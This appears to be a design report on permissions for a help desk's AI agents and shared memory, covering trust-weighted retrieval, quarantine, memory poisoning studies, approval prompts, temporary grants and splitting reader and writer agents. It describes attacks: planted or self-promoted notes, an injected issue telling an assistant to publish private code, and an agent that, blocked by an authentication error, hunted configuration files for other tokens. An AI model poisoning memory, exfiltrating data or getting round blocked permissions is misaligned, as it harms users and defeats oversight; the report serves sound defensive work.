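The rule and numbers below are illustrative. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes retrieval of the same form, but with a weight between 0 and 1 for each memory's importance instead of its trust.

A customer writes that the shop charged her twice, and an agent searches for advice. A verified note says to check the bank reference and then refund the second charge. Another agent has just added a note that says to refund both charges at once. The new note's wording is closer to the customer's, but it starts with a trust level of 0.3, like all new notes.

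| Note | Similarity | Trust | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified note | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| New note, as written | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| New note, after someone raises its trust | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The note's score can't exceed 0.30 however well the agent words it, because similarity can't exceed 1. Raising the note's trust to 1.0 moves it to first place, as would any value above 0.75. The change affects every reader and every later search, even though the note's text stays the same. An agent that can both add notes and raise their trust can publish verified advice on its own, so the low default no longer protects anyone.

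An agent can make up for some of this by writing in bulk. If the search returns four notes and only one verified note is relevant, the agent could fill the other three places with versions of the same false claim. In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that looks for agreement among retrieved memories. With three paraphrased copies of a false claim in the store, 36.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 68.1% with five copies. So the permission to add notes also needs a limit on how many an agent can add.

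Trust can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. *CAMeR* (2026) multiplies similarity by a weight that grows with use. Each time a query matches a memory, the software multiplies that memory's weight by 0.99 and adds 0.2, up to a maximum of 1. This is a reasonable way to decide which memories to keep. But if the help desk used the weight as a trust level, four matching searches would raise a new note from 0.3 to 1.0, and an agent with permission only to search and add could promote its own notes.

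Basing trust in a note on its author's record has a similar weakness. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes an agent that behaves normally for a long time, gains trust, and then begins to write false memories. The paper describes this as the hardest kind of attack to detect.

### The argument over quarantine

Agents read far more notes than the staff do, so they are likely to find a bad one first. If the reply agent finds a note with an instruction to ask customers for their card numbers by email, it can quarantine the note within seconds, at any hour. The text remains in the store, and a reviewer who disagrees can release it.

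Withholding untrusted entries is more restrictive than adding a warning label, but it is safer because models don't reliably follow labels. Li and colleagues compared withholding such entries with passing them to the model labeled as mere reports. Switching from withholding to labeling raised the attack success rate from 2.6% to 6.2% on GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% on the older GPT-4o-mini.

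Quarantine can hide true notes as quickly as false ones, which is the case against it. Suppose the store contains the warning "Never change a refund account because of an email", and an attacker uses a ticket to persuade the refund agent that the warning is out of date. If the agent quarantines it, the other agents lose the warning and no call fails. Staff are unlikely to notice that the warning is missing, whereas they can come across a false note and object to it.

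Quarantine also affects the ranking. The advice to refund both charges scored 0.24, well behind the verified note's 0.60. If a deceived agent quarantines the verified note, the bad advice may rank first, even though the agent hasn't raised the trust of any entry.

Both sides assume that a quarantined note disappears from the results. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested a related assumption on five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee). Many such systems mark an outdated record as revoked but keep it for the history. The researchers gave each system an outdated policy that permitted something harmful and a newer policy that prohibited it, then asked an ordinary question.

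None of the five systems enforced the revocation in every case. Some failures occurred because the system never recorded the revocation, others because it recorded the revocation but didn't show it to the application, and others because the search ignored a visible revocation mark. Two systems returned both the revoked policy and the current one, and ranked the revoked one higher in every scenario. Agents using those two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The models received only the text of the records, so they could not tell which policy was current.

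The remedy for revoked policies also applies to quarantined notes, though the two aren't quite the same. Every search has to check each note's status and leave out quarantined notes before the model receives anything.

### Four rules for the help desk

The help desk could **bar its agents from quarantining or flagging notes**. An agent that found a bad note could only tell a person about it or add a note contradicting it. This protects true notes from deceived agents, but a bad note stays in use until a staff member happens to read it. It suits a small store that somebody goes through every week.

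**Flagging alone** alerts a reviewer to the bad note but leaves it in use. If an agent flags a note at 6 p.m. on Friday and the reviewer arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday, other agents can keep following it for 63 hours. The advantage is that a deceived agent can do little harm beyond wasting the reviewer's time.

**Quarantine with prompt review, but no release**, reverses these risks. The bad note goes out of use at once, but a true note that an agent quarantines by mistake stays missing until the review. The choice between flagging and quarantine therefore depends on whether a bad note in use or a missing true note would do more harm before the review. A gap of a few hours hardly matters for the tip about error 51, but if the warning about refund accounts is missing for that long, a customer could lose her refund.

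The company can handle that difference by keeping a short list of protected notes, which agents may flag but not quarantine. It can also limit each agent to, say, five quarantines a day and treat any further ones as flags, so that one deceived agent can't quarantine the whole store.

Agents should not be able to release the notes they quarantine. An agent that can release notes can also restore bad ones that other agents have removed, and an attacker could write a ticket telling it to do so. Releases should be rare enough that leaving them to people adds little work.

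The last option is to **allow everything**, including releases and changes to trust. This is fastest and may be acceptable if the agents read only what the company's own staff write. But support agents read messages from strangers all day. One deceived agent could quarantine the verified note about double charges, raise the trust of its own note and release any bad note from quarantine. Even agents that haven't been deceived could disagree about a note and keep reversing each other's changes.

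For this help desk, quarantine with prompt review is the best of the four. If nobody looks at the queue for weeks, quarantine amounts to deletion, and flagging is safer.

### The one-way rule and the Biba integrity model

Under the recommended rule, an agent can take a note out of use but can't put it back, and the same reasoning would keep it from raising a note's trust level. A similar model from security engineering, Biba's integrity model of 1977, assigns levels to programs and data according to how reliable they are. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the model's two rules and applies them to agents. A program may not read data below its own level unless it drops to that level, and it may not write to anything above its level. So when an agent reads a stranger's ticket, it drops to the ticket's level and can no longer authorise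 anything that requires a higher level.

The ban on raising trust follows directly from "no write up", but a strict reading of that rule would also forbid quarantining a verified note, because this changes the status of a note above the agent's level. The one-way rule makes an exception because a quarantine can't give false text a high trust level, although it can remove a true note that ranked above the false text. Prompt review, the daily cap and the list of protected notes limit the damage from that exception.

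Lowering an agent's level whenever it reads something unreliable also causes trouble at a help desk. All three agents would fall to the lowest level after reading the first ticket of the day, and so would everything they wrote afterwards. *ClawMMU* (2026) applies this policy to agent memory by giving each new entry the lowest authority of anything that went into it. Only the owner may raise an entry's authority.

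Li and colleagues' system makes finer distinctions. It breaks what the agent reads into separate statements and gives each a kind. From weakest to strongest, the kinds are description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. Each source also has an authority, which is the strongest kind it may establish, and a statement counts only as the weaker of the two:

effective level = min(kind, authority)

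A web page has the authority to describe things but not to grant permission. If a page contains the sentence "the manager has approved this refund", which is worded as a permission, the system stores it as a report of what the page contains. The agent can use that report to answer a question about the page but not to approve the refund. An instruction from the user in the same conversation keeps the user's authority.

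The systems differ on who may raise a trust level. In Li and colleagues' design, the user must explicitly ask the agent to keep something. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires at least two independent parties, so deceiving one isn't enough. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single user is a weak point, because if an assistant suggests remembering a web page's recommendation and the user agrees, the recommendation gains the user's authority.

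### How existing memory servers divide permissions

Several memory servers already offer some of these divisions. Their documentation is a useful source of designs, but it isn't evidence that any of them is safe.

The most common division is between reading and writing. Zep's *Context MCP Server* classifies each tool as read or write. Connections allow writing by default, but an administrator can make any connection read-only, and a separate switch turns off writing for the whole account. That switch would be useful if a bad note were spreading and nobody yet knew its source. The two write tools only add information, either to the user's own memory or to a shared one, so write permission is fairly narrow.

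In other products the write permission is broader. Hoard's *Security* describes separate scopes for searching, fetching items, reading memory and writing memory, but the writing scope covers every tool that writes memory. An older scope, called "memory", allows both reading and writing, so anyone who grants it just to let an agent read also lets the agent write. Hoard also limits how fast a client can add memories, by default to 60 a minute. This would slow down a runaway loop, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who needs to add only five notes.

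A separate set of administrative tools looks closer to what the help desk needs. The open-source server memory-system (2026) gives agents a regular set of tools and reserves another for privileged callers. The privileged tools mostly manage users, access keys and tenants (the separate areas that different customers have on one server). Agents can still use the regular tools to update or delete notes, or to mark a note as superseded by a new one, which automatically archives the old note. An agent that can supersede a note can hide it without a quarantine tool, so the company would have to withhold both.

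Giving agents and reviewers different permissions may not work if they share one credential. agent-memory-mcp lets clients promote notes to "canonical", meaning confirmed knowledge, and factors trust into its ranking of results. Its instructions for a shared server set up a single access token. If all three help-desk agents used that token, the server would have no obvious way to limit the agents to adding notes while letting a reviewer promote notes.

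Agent Memory Control Plane comes closest to the one-way rule. A connection is read-only unless a trusted operator starts it with permission to propose entries. Approving entries requires a separate connection, which the proposing agent shouldn't have. The server rejects calls in which an agent names itself as the reviewer. Its developers warn that the server isn't an authentication boundary, because anyone who can edit its settings or database can bypass the rules. An agent with a shell on the same machine might be able to make such edits.

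Some products quarantine text automatically. MemoryGuard lets agents write without waiting for approval, quarantines text that looks like a password or access key, and has people review the exceptions later. This works because passwords and keys have recognisable forms, unlike false advice about refunds.

### What an attacker can do through everyday writes

Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile material into an agent's memory so that later sessions rely on it. An attacker may not need any of the administrative operations to do this. The attacker puts the material where the agent will read it, such as in a ticket, and the agent stores it using its ordinary permission to add notes.

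In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Planted material got into OpenClaw's memory in 34% of cases and into Hermes's in 67%. Once stored, it changed the agent's behaviour in a later session 17% of the time for OpenClaw and 65% for Hermes. Across both steps, roughly one attempt in twenty worked against OpenClaw and more than two in five against Hermes.

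Hermes saves memories more readily than OpenClaw and loads them at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves them only when it searches. A company can therefore reduce the risk considerably by changing settings other than permissions. Both agents ran on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, and a different model might produce quite different figures.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used a more recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and followed agents through longer series of tasks. They planted one piece of hostile text in each series and tested five memory systems. When all the tasks were of one type, such as banking, the text affected at least one later task in 15–46% of runs, depending on the memory system. When they tailored the text to each system, the range was 30–71%.

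A separate set of runs with mixed tasks began with about 50 ordinary conversations already in memory. This weakened the attacks on all five systems, and Letta showed no effect on later tasks. An established memory may therefore be harder to poison than a new one. On Memora, however, 45% of these runs were still affected at some point.

The agents also copied the planted text into new memories as they worked. In tests of the tailored text on a system called A-MEM, 63% of the later searches that returned any planted material returned at least one of these copies. Quarantining only the original note would have left the copies in use.

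Screening notes as agents write them catches only some attacks. The best detector that Dash and colleagues tried caught 68% of attacks overall, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary information. *MemPoison* (2026) also found that defences applied when notes are written are much weaker against less direct attacks.

The result was worse for plain falsehoods. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026), who develops the memory system Aegis, added false statements to it until they made up 1.2% of the store. The share of questions the agent answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. Aegis screens everything before storing it and catches 83% of indirect prompt injections, but it refused none of the 360 false statements. A false sentence about how many playlists somebody has looks just like a true one, so a program that reads only the sentence can't tell them apart.

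### Recorded origin, low default trust and version history

Even if the server can't recognise a false note, it can record where the note came from. For the help desk, it would store the agent's login, the ticket the agent was working on and the notes it had just read. The server should fill in these details itself, since a deceived agent might get them wrong. A reviewer who finds a bad note can then find everything that agents wrote after reading it, including copies. Dash and colleagues also recommend recording origins, so that the search can demote or quarantine entries from untrusted sources.

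Acting on origin too crudely makes a shared memory useless. Li and colleagues tested an agent that answers questions about patients' records from a memory that several users share, while one of those users planted misleading entries. Withholding whole records of untrusted origin stopped the attacks, and so did giving each user a separate memory. But these methods also removed 70.4% and 71.4% of the memories that legitimate questions would have retrieved. With Li and colleagues' finer labels, the loss was 2.0%. The agent still drafted code for the wrong patient in 72.4% of the targeted questions, and a check on the tool call stopped all of that code from running. (They built the winning system and ran its rivals themselves, so an independent comparison might be less lopsided.)

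Low trust can also push useful new notes down the ranking. Under the multiplication rule, a new note with a trust score of 0.3 ranks below any verified note with a similarity above 0.3, even if the new note answers the question perfectly. Karunanidhi measured the effect of trust in Aegis, which adds a weighted trust score to a weighted similarity score. At the weight Aegis shipped with, trust made no detectable difference. It could offset a similarity gap of up to 0.175, but the false statements had gained 0.32 by resembling the questions.

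A much larger weight did raise accuracy, from 32% to 70%, when most of the untrusted notes were harmless and the answers were in trusted ones. But when the true answers were in untrusted notes, the ranking excluded all of them, and accuracy fell to 4%. A help desk could easily have this problem, because its newest and most useful notes come from agents that have just read a customer's message.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works well in both situations and suggests reserving places in the results for new notes instead, but did not build such a system. A search at the help desk might return eight verified notes and two new ones marked as unchecked. A reviewer who verified good notes quickly would help at least as much.

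Version history lets the company undo edits and deletions that it discovers later. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that keeps an append-only log, takes snapshots of the whole memory and can restore any of them. Restoring a snapshot also removes every good note added since it was taken, so it suits widespread damage better than a single bad note. As with the deleted backups described earlier, the history has to be somewhere the agents can't delete it.

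*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found any form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works on agents with persistent memory. Even fewer had a way to reverse an action the agent had already taken because of a bad memory, such as making a payment.

### Permissions for the three agents

With these remedies, the help desk could divide the operations as follows. Reviewers are staff who know the work well enough to judge a note. The company would set the daily limits.

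| Operation | Agents | Reviewers | What the server enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and read | Yes | Yes | Agents never receive quarantined notes, and searching doesn't raise trust |
| Add a note | Yes | Yes | Trust starts at 0.3; the server records the origin; each agent has a daily limit |
| Edit one's own note | Yes | Yes | Trust returns to 0.3, and the old version stays in the history |
| Flag | Yes | Yes | The flag goes to the review queue |
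| Quarantine | Yes, except protected notes | Yes | The server alerts a reviewer at once; after five a day, an agent's quarantines become flags |
| Release | No | Yes | The server records who released the note and why |
| Lower trust | Own notes only | Yes | Low trust alone never leads to deletion |
| Raise trust | No | Yes, except on their own notes | The new level applies only to the version the reviewer read |
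| Delete | No | Yes | Staff can recover the note for 30 days |
| Change access | No | No, administrators only | No agent holds a credential that permits it |

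## Handling writes that fall outside the agent's scope

The tool server blocked the request to share ticket 2042 with the customer's accountant. If the request was genuine, somebody still has to share the ticket.

An agent that is refused a write may try to make it some other way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents by design look for alternative paths after a refusal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log in which an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, instead of asking for permission, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A company that blocks a write should therefore provide a legitimate way to get it done.

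| Route | What happens with ticket 2042 | Who can change who sees the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent fills in a change request, and a staff member checks it and makes the change | Staff only |
| Approval | The agent stops and asks, a staff member says yes, and the agent makes the change | The agent, once for each approval |
| Temporary grant | The agent receives permission to share this one ticket for ten minutes | The agent, until the grant expires |

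### Proposing a change and applying it

An agent that proposes changes only needs to write where its writing has no effect until someone accepts it. Draft replies and pull requests work this way, as does a candidate note in a shared memory if searches exclude it until a reviewer accepts it.

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it. An agent that works on cloud infrastructure may write a change and run the plan, which previews its effects. The change then goes through the same review as one written by a person before it is applied. A coding agent may save work to its own branch and open a pull request, but it may not merge it.

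Software can also apply the changes an agent requests. In GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent runs with read-only access and requests an action, such as creating an issue, in a fixed format. After the agent finishes, a separate job with permission to write issues creates the issue. GitHub points out that even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the repository. But if the job creates every correctly formatted issue, a deceived agent can still get false or private text posted. To reduce this risk, GitHub runs redaction and detection steps before the job creates the issue. The separation itself reliably limits only the kinds and number of writes the agent can request.

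For changes that need human judgement, the person who applies the proposal should not be the one who asked for it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that if a repository requires approvals, the approval of the user who asked GitHub's coding agent for the work doesn't count, so another reviewer has to approve it. Otherwise a developer could have the agent write a change and then approve it herself, without a second person reviewing it.

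The second reviewer no longer has to be a person, however. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), a repository can let Copilot's approval count toward the required number. The feature is in public preview and off by default. It could save a lot of time on routine changes, but text that deceives the model writing the code might also deceive the model reviewing it. A team that turns it on would be wise to keep a human reviewer for changes to permissions or build scripts.

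A proposal can also change after someone has approved it. If new commits (saved changes) arrive after Copilot approves a pull request, GitHub cancels the approval, as it does with a human's approval. The help desk needs the same rule. If a staff member approves sharing ticket 2042 with one address and the agent then edits the address, the software should ask her to approve the change.

The main drawback of proposing a write is the wait. A customer can probably wait an hour for her accountant to get access. But an agent that needs the result of a write before its next step would have to stop and start many times, so proposals suit changes at the end of a job.

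### Asking a person to approve an action

With an approval prompt, the agent pauses, shows someone the action and carries it out if they approve. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific workflows that offers both proposals and approvals. At its "assist" level, the agent only suggests changes and the user makes them. At its default "approve" level, the agent makes changes itself but needs approval for some of them.

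The agent can read logs and edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking. It needs confirmation to submit a workflow or to write anywhere else in the user's home directory. Those other home directory writes need confirmation because the directory contains settings for the shell and the agent, and editing them could change what the agent may do without asking.

A prompt protects the user only if she reads it and can tell whether the action is safe.

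### The 93% figure

People who doubt that users read prompts often cite the statistic that users of one coding agent approved 93% of them. Parkinson and colleagues cite it too, attributing it to a vendor. The vendor is Anthropic, which published the figure in its March 2026 post on Claude Code's auto mode, a setting in which a model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic gives the figure in a single sentence, saying that users accept 93% of manual prompts. It doesn't say how many prompts or users it counted, over what period, or how it treated commands that users had allowed in advance.

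The figure shows that prompts seldom stop Claude Code from doing what it was about to do, but not whether anyone was paying attention. If 95 of every 100 commands are harmless, a developer who reads every prompt and judges it correctly will approve 95%, and one who never reads any will approve 100%. Both rates are high, and the important difference is whether the five harmful commands are approved, which an overall approval rate doesn't reveal.

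Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97% and reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve individual commands reflexively. This is plausible, but users also judge the whole approach when they review a plan, so most of the commands that carry out an accepted plan should be acceptable to them.

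The same post reports a direct test of attention. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers who saw the dangerous prompt early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

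Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had no code of their own to lose, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Even if developers working on their own projects were three times as likely to catch a dangerous command, they would still approve more than half. These results are much stronger evidence of inattention than the 93% figure, though an independent repeat on real projects would be better still.

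*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts a session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. Some reports evidently fall into both groups. Because the sample includes only mishaps, it can't show how often approval works.

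### Making prompts worth reading

Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help much when the prompt is uninformative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that some products show only a request to allow an action, with no context. Most prompts in real products show the raw command on one line. A developer can read "python3 setup.py" carefully and still not know what the script will do.

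For ticket 2042, the prompt "Allow update_ticket?" would be nearly useless. A better one would show that the change lets someone at an outside address read all the customer's messages, that the request came by email, and that staff can later withdraw access but can't undo what the recipient has read. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action.

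Some actions are dangerous only because of earlier ones. For example, an agent might copy customer records into an empty folder and later ask to share the folder with a supplier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links a request to related earlier actions, so the reviewer can see their combined effect.

The software that issues credentials can write the explanation of the agent's request from facts it holds, such as the task, the access requested and whether the session has read private data. The agent should not write the explanation itself because, as Parkinson and colleagues point out, an attacker who has injected instructions also controls how the agent describes its request.

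Another remedy is to ask people for approval less often. In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits those inside the project without a check. A separate classifier model checks most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or what the agent has read, so neither can lead it to allow an action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

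Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a classifier might wrongly treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history.

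Auto mode can reasonably replace a person who approves everything, but it is a poor substitute for careful human review. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### The debate among US agencies

In 2026, officials from several US federal agencies disagreed publicly about whether a person can approve or reject every AI action before it goes ahead.

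FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* reports that Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the Department of Transportation, would like agents to start trucking company inspections by requesting documents. The unit that oversees those companies handles about 500,000 inspections a year. Saini saw no option but to remove the person for such uses: "Otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor." At the same conference in May, Melody Bell, who directs an environmental office at the Department of Energy, said it would never remove people from the process.

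FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* reports that in October Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contract support. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, told the same meeting that the human "has always to be in the loop" (MeriTalk, 2026). Kevin Walsh of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, worried that the government lacks enough oversight or understanding of the technology. His concern is a reason for more human review, but it also supports Rojas's claim that agencies lack the people to do it.

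Rojas and Saini are closer than their quotations suggest, since neither argued for unsupervised agents with broad write access. Rojas would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency monitored its networks continuously, and he said he would not give an agent the same access he has. Saini proposed handing "benign decisions" over to agents.

Whether an agency can afford human review depends largely on how many steps it reviews. If an employee spent two minutes approving each of the 500,000 inspections, the work would take about 16,700 hours a year, or roughly nine full-time jobs. If each inspection produced ten prompts, approving them all would take more than ninety people. The experiment with paid testers suggests that these reviewers would still miss most of the dangerous prompts.

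Always requiring a person's involvement doesn't guarantee useful oversight. The FedScoop opinion piece *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* argues that a reviewer can satisfy this requirement on paper while lacking the time, information or authority to object. Agencies should therefore reserve human review for the few actions that can't be undone or that change what others are allowed to do, and give reviewers enough time to decide.

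### Temporary grants

Approving actions one at a time is impractical when a job needs many related writes. If the help desk reorganises and an agent has to move 300 tickets to a new team, a manager could give it one hour's permission to move those tickets instead of approving each move.

Microsoft recommends giving an agent a minimal role, adding access when a particular workflow needs it and removing it automatically when the workflow ends. Security engineers call this just-in-time access. The agent keeps the same identity throughout, so administrators can still trace its actions in the logs.

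Otherwise, according to Microsoft, a team tends to give an agent a "Reader" role because its first job is only to find problems, then grant it broad write access when the job grows to include fixing them. Even if the team regards this access as temporary, it becomes permanent in practice unless it has an expiry date.

A short-lived credential provides that date. GitHub, for example, can issue a token that expires after an hour and covers only named repositories and permissions. But the agent must not hold a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new credentials when the old ones expire. Thakker told Help Net Security that a refresh token would in effect be a long-lived secret.

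He also described agents running under one engineer's account that spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. At that average rate, a grant that expired after 20 minutes would have limited the loss to around $4,600 if nobody renewed it.

### Elastic least privilege

If a person has to decide on every temporary grant, the approval prompts return in another form. Elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, lets software make most of these decisions within limits that people set in advance. It has five main parts:

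- The **baseline** is the access an agent always holds, at no cost.
- The **envelope** is the most access it can receive without a change of policy. The agent's owner sets it.
- The **ceiling** forbids certain operations and combinations of access altogether. The organisation's security staff set it.
- A **lease** is a temporary grant with a time limit. In the worked example, a lease to read can last up to 60 minutes and a lease to write up to 20.
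- The **budget** is an allowance that pays for each minute of access above the baseline and refills over time.

A trusted program called the issuer hands out credentials and enforces these limits, whatever the agent's model does. When the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all the extra access. If a request is within the envelope and the ceiling but the budget is too low for it, the issuer refers it to the owner.

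The cost of access is:

cost per minute = stiffness × the sum of (power × hardening) over all current leases

Power is the earlier score of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Hardening starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. Stiffness rises as the session gets closer to a combination that the ceiling forbids. In the example, that combination comes from Meta's Rule of Two: untrusted input, sensitive data, and an ability to change state or communicate externally. Stiffness is 1.5 when the session has one of these properties and 3 when it has two, at which point the issuer refuses any request that would add the third.

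In the earlier example of the failing build, the coding assistant's baseline lets it read public issues, so its session already has one property, untrusted input. Reading the code has a power of 1, so it uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository would add a power of 3 and a second property, so reading and writing together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

| Plan | Calculation | Cost |
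|---|---|---|
| Read for 6 minutes, then read and write for 6 | 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 | 93 |
| Read and write for 12 minutes | 12 × 12 | 144 |
| Read and write for 20 minutes | 20 × 12 | 240 |

Parkinson and colleagues compare the first plan with the last. In the first plan, the rate while writing is 14 instead of 12 because write access is the agent's second request in a few minutes. This report adds the middle row to separate two sources of the saving. Returning write access after 12 minutes saves 96 units, and waiting to request it until the diagnosis is finished saves another 51.

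Like the timings, these unit figures come from an illustrative simulation. They aren't estimates of loss or of the chance of an attack. The example budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so it would easily cover the 240-unit plan too. The agent would choose the plan that uses fewer units only if its model took unit use into account, and nobody has yet tested whether it does in this system.

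The budget firmly limits exposure, meaning the power of the extra access multiplied by how long the agent holds it. An agent that starts with a full budget can use at most 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 units in an hour, unless the owner approves more. At the lowest possible rates, that is enough for write access to five repositories for the whole hour.

But limiting exposure doesn't limit harm, because an agent can do serious damage in the first few seconds of a lease. The limit also covers only access that passes through the issuer, so it would not have counted the token the agent found on a PocketOS user's machine in the Railway case.

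### Why the ceiling remembers what an agent has read

The second half of the simulation shows why a session's earlier actions matter. The assistant is summarising issues in a public repository, and one issue contains a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The assistant starts requesting read access to private repositories, one a minute.

Each request uses more of the budget than the one before, and total use rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. After eight repositories, the budget can't cover a ninth. The issuer refers the decision to the owner and adds later requests to the same message, so the owner sees one request for 22 private repositories during a task that should be summarizing issues. When the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws access to the first eight.

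Fifteen minutes later, the assistant tries to open a public pull request. It can no longer read private code, so a check of only its current access would find no problem. But the code it read earlier is still in its context, and it could copy that code into the pull request. The issuer therefore records every property the session has ever had. This session has had access to sensitive data and has read untrusted text, and the ceiling forbids adding an external channel to a session that has done both. The issuer refuses the pull request, as it had refused an earlier one. The ceiling prevents the disclosure here, while the budget only limits how much private code the assistant can read.

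The record lasts until the system discards the session's context. Agents can't clear it by starting a new session, because only the owner can start one. Any helper agents inherit the same record and budget.

This rule also blocks legitimate work. Suppose a company decides to release some of its private code and asks an agent to copy it into a public repository. If the session has also read an issue filed by a stranger, the agent can't publish the code. Starting a new session doesn't help if it has to read the same kinds of material. The owner must either approve a specific exception or have a trusted process clean the material and pass it to a separate session.

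At a help desk, someone would have to approve every reply, as under the Rule of Two. An attacker could also use up an agent's budget. No data would leak, but the agent would have to stop work until the budget refilled or the owner stepped in.

### Dividing the work between a reader and a writer

If one agent can't safely read strangers' text and also make consequential writes, a company might split those jobs between two agents. According to MeriTalk, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal recommended this at the October meeting, with each agent holding only the privileges its tasks require.

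At the help desk, the reader agent would receive the customer's message and fill in a form with an order number and one of ten categories, such as "double charge". The writer agent would see only the form and use it to set the ticket's team and labels. An instruction hidden in the message would reach only the reader, which would have no tools to carry it out.

The protection depends on the form. If the form includes a free-text summary, the reader may copy the hidden instruction into it, and the writer may then follow that instruction. A form with only fixed choices and a validated order number prevents this. A deceived reader can still choose the wrong category, and the writer can't detect the error because it never sees the original message.

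*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) combines such a reader with a design called plan-then-execute. A planner writes a complete list of steps before the agent reads anything from outside, and an executor carries them out in order. In the usual agent loop, by contrast, hostile text in one result can influence every later choice.

The executor also receives tools one step at a time, as in causal gating. If it reads a planted instruction while calculating a total, the instruction can't make it send an email at that step or add a step to the plan.

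Malicious text in a tool result can still affect the content of steps already in the agent's plan. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a plan to find a company report on the web, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. Someone who controls the website can plant a fraudulent link in the report, and the agent may then include that link in the email while following the plan exactly. They therefore recommend cleaning tool results before passing them on, filtering what the agent sends out and requiring human approval for critical or irreversible actions.

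A fixed plan also works badly when the right action depends on what the agent reads. For a new ticket, the planner can write "read the message, choose a team, set the team". Ticket 2042 needs a change in who can see it, but the planner has no way to include that step before the ticket is read. The planner could revise the plan afterward, but then the customer's text could influence the new plan. For the help desk, it would be safer to stop the plan at that point and pass the ticket to a person.

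### How permissions recombine

Dividing the work limits what each agent can do on its own, but the agents still have to pass information to each other, and this can combine their permissions. Suppose a research agent can read private customer records and write summaries to a shared folder, and a publishing agent can read that folder and post to the company's website. Private customer information could then end up on the website, even though neither agent can both read the records and publish them.

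*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives a way to look for such combinations before an attack. The method draws a link from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read. If two agents can message each other, the method includes links in both directions, because even a helper that only answers requests might return hostile text. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach through these links. In the example, the research agent's effective autonomy includes posting to the website.

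The method also detects cases in which an agent can influence a decision about its own access. In Parisel's worked example, one agent writes evidence to a queue, and a second agent reads it before deciding whether to release something to the first. The first agent can't approve its own request, but it supplies the evidence for the decision. A help desk would have the same weakness if it used a second agent to review the sorting agent's proposals. If the email in ticket 2042 convinced the sorting agent, the reasons that agent gave in its proposal might convince the reviewing agent too.

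In a large company, almost every agent may be able to influence many others, so Parisel keeps only the links that connect distant parts of the organisation. The distance between two resources is:

distance = sensitivity × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the level of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at level 0. Sensitivity ranges from 1 to 2. For highly sensitive resources with a factor of 1.75, the distance is 0.875 if they share only the company and about 0.22 if they share a division. The company chooses a threshold and reviews links whose distance reaches it.

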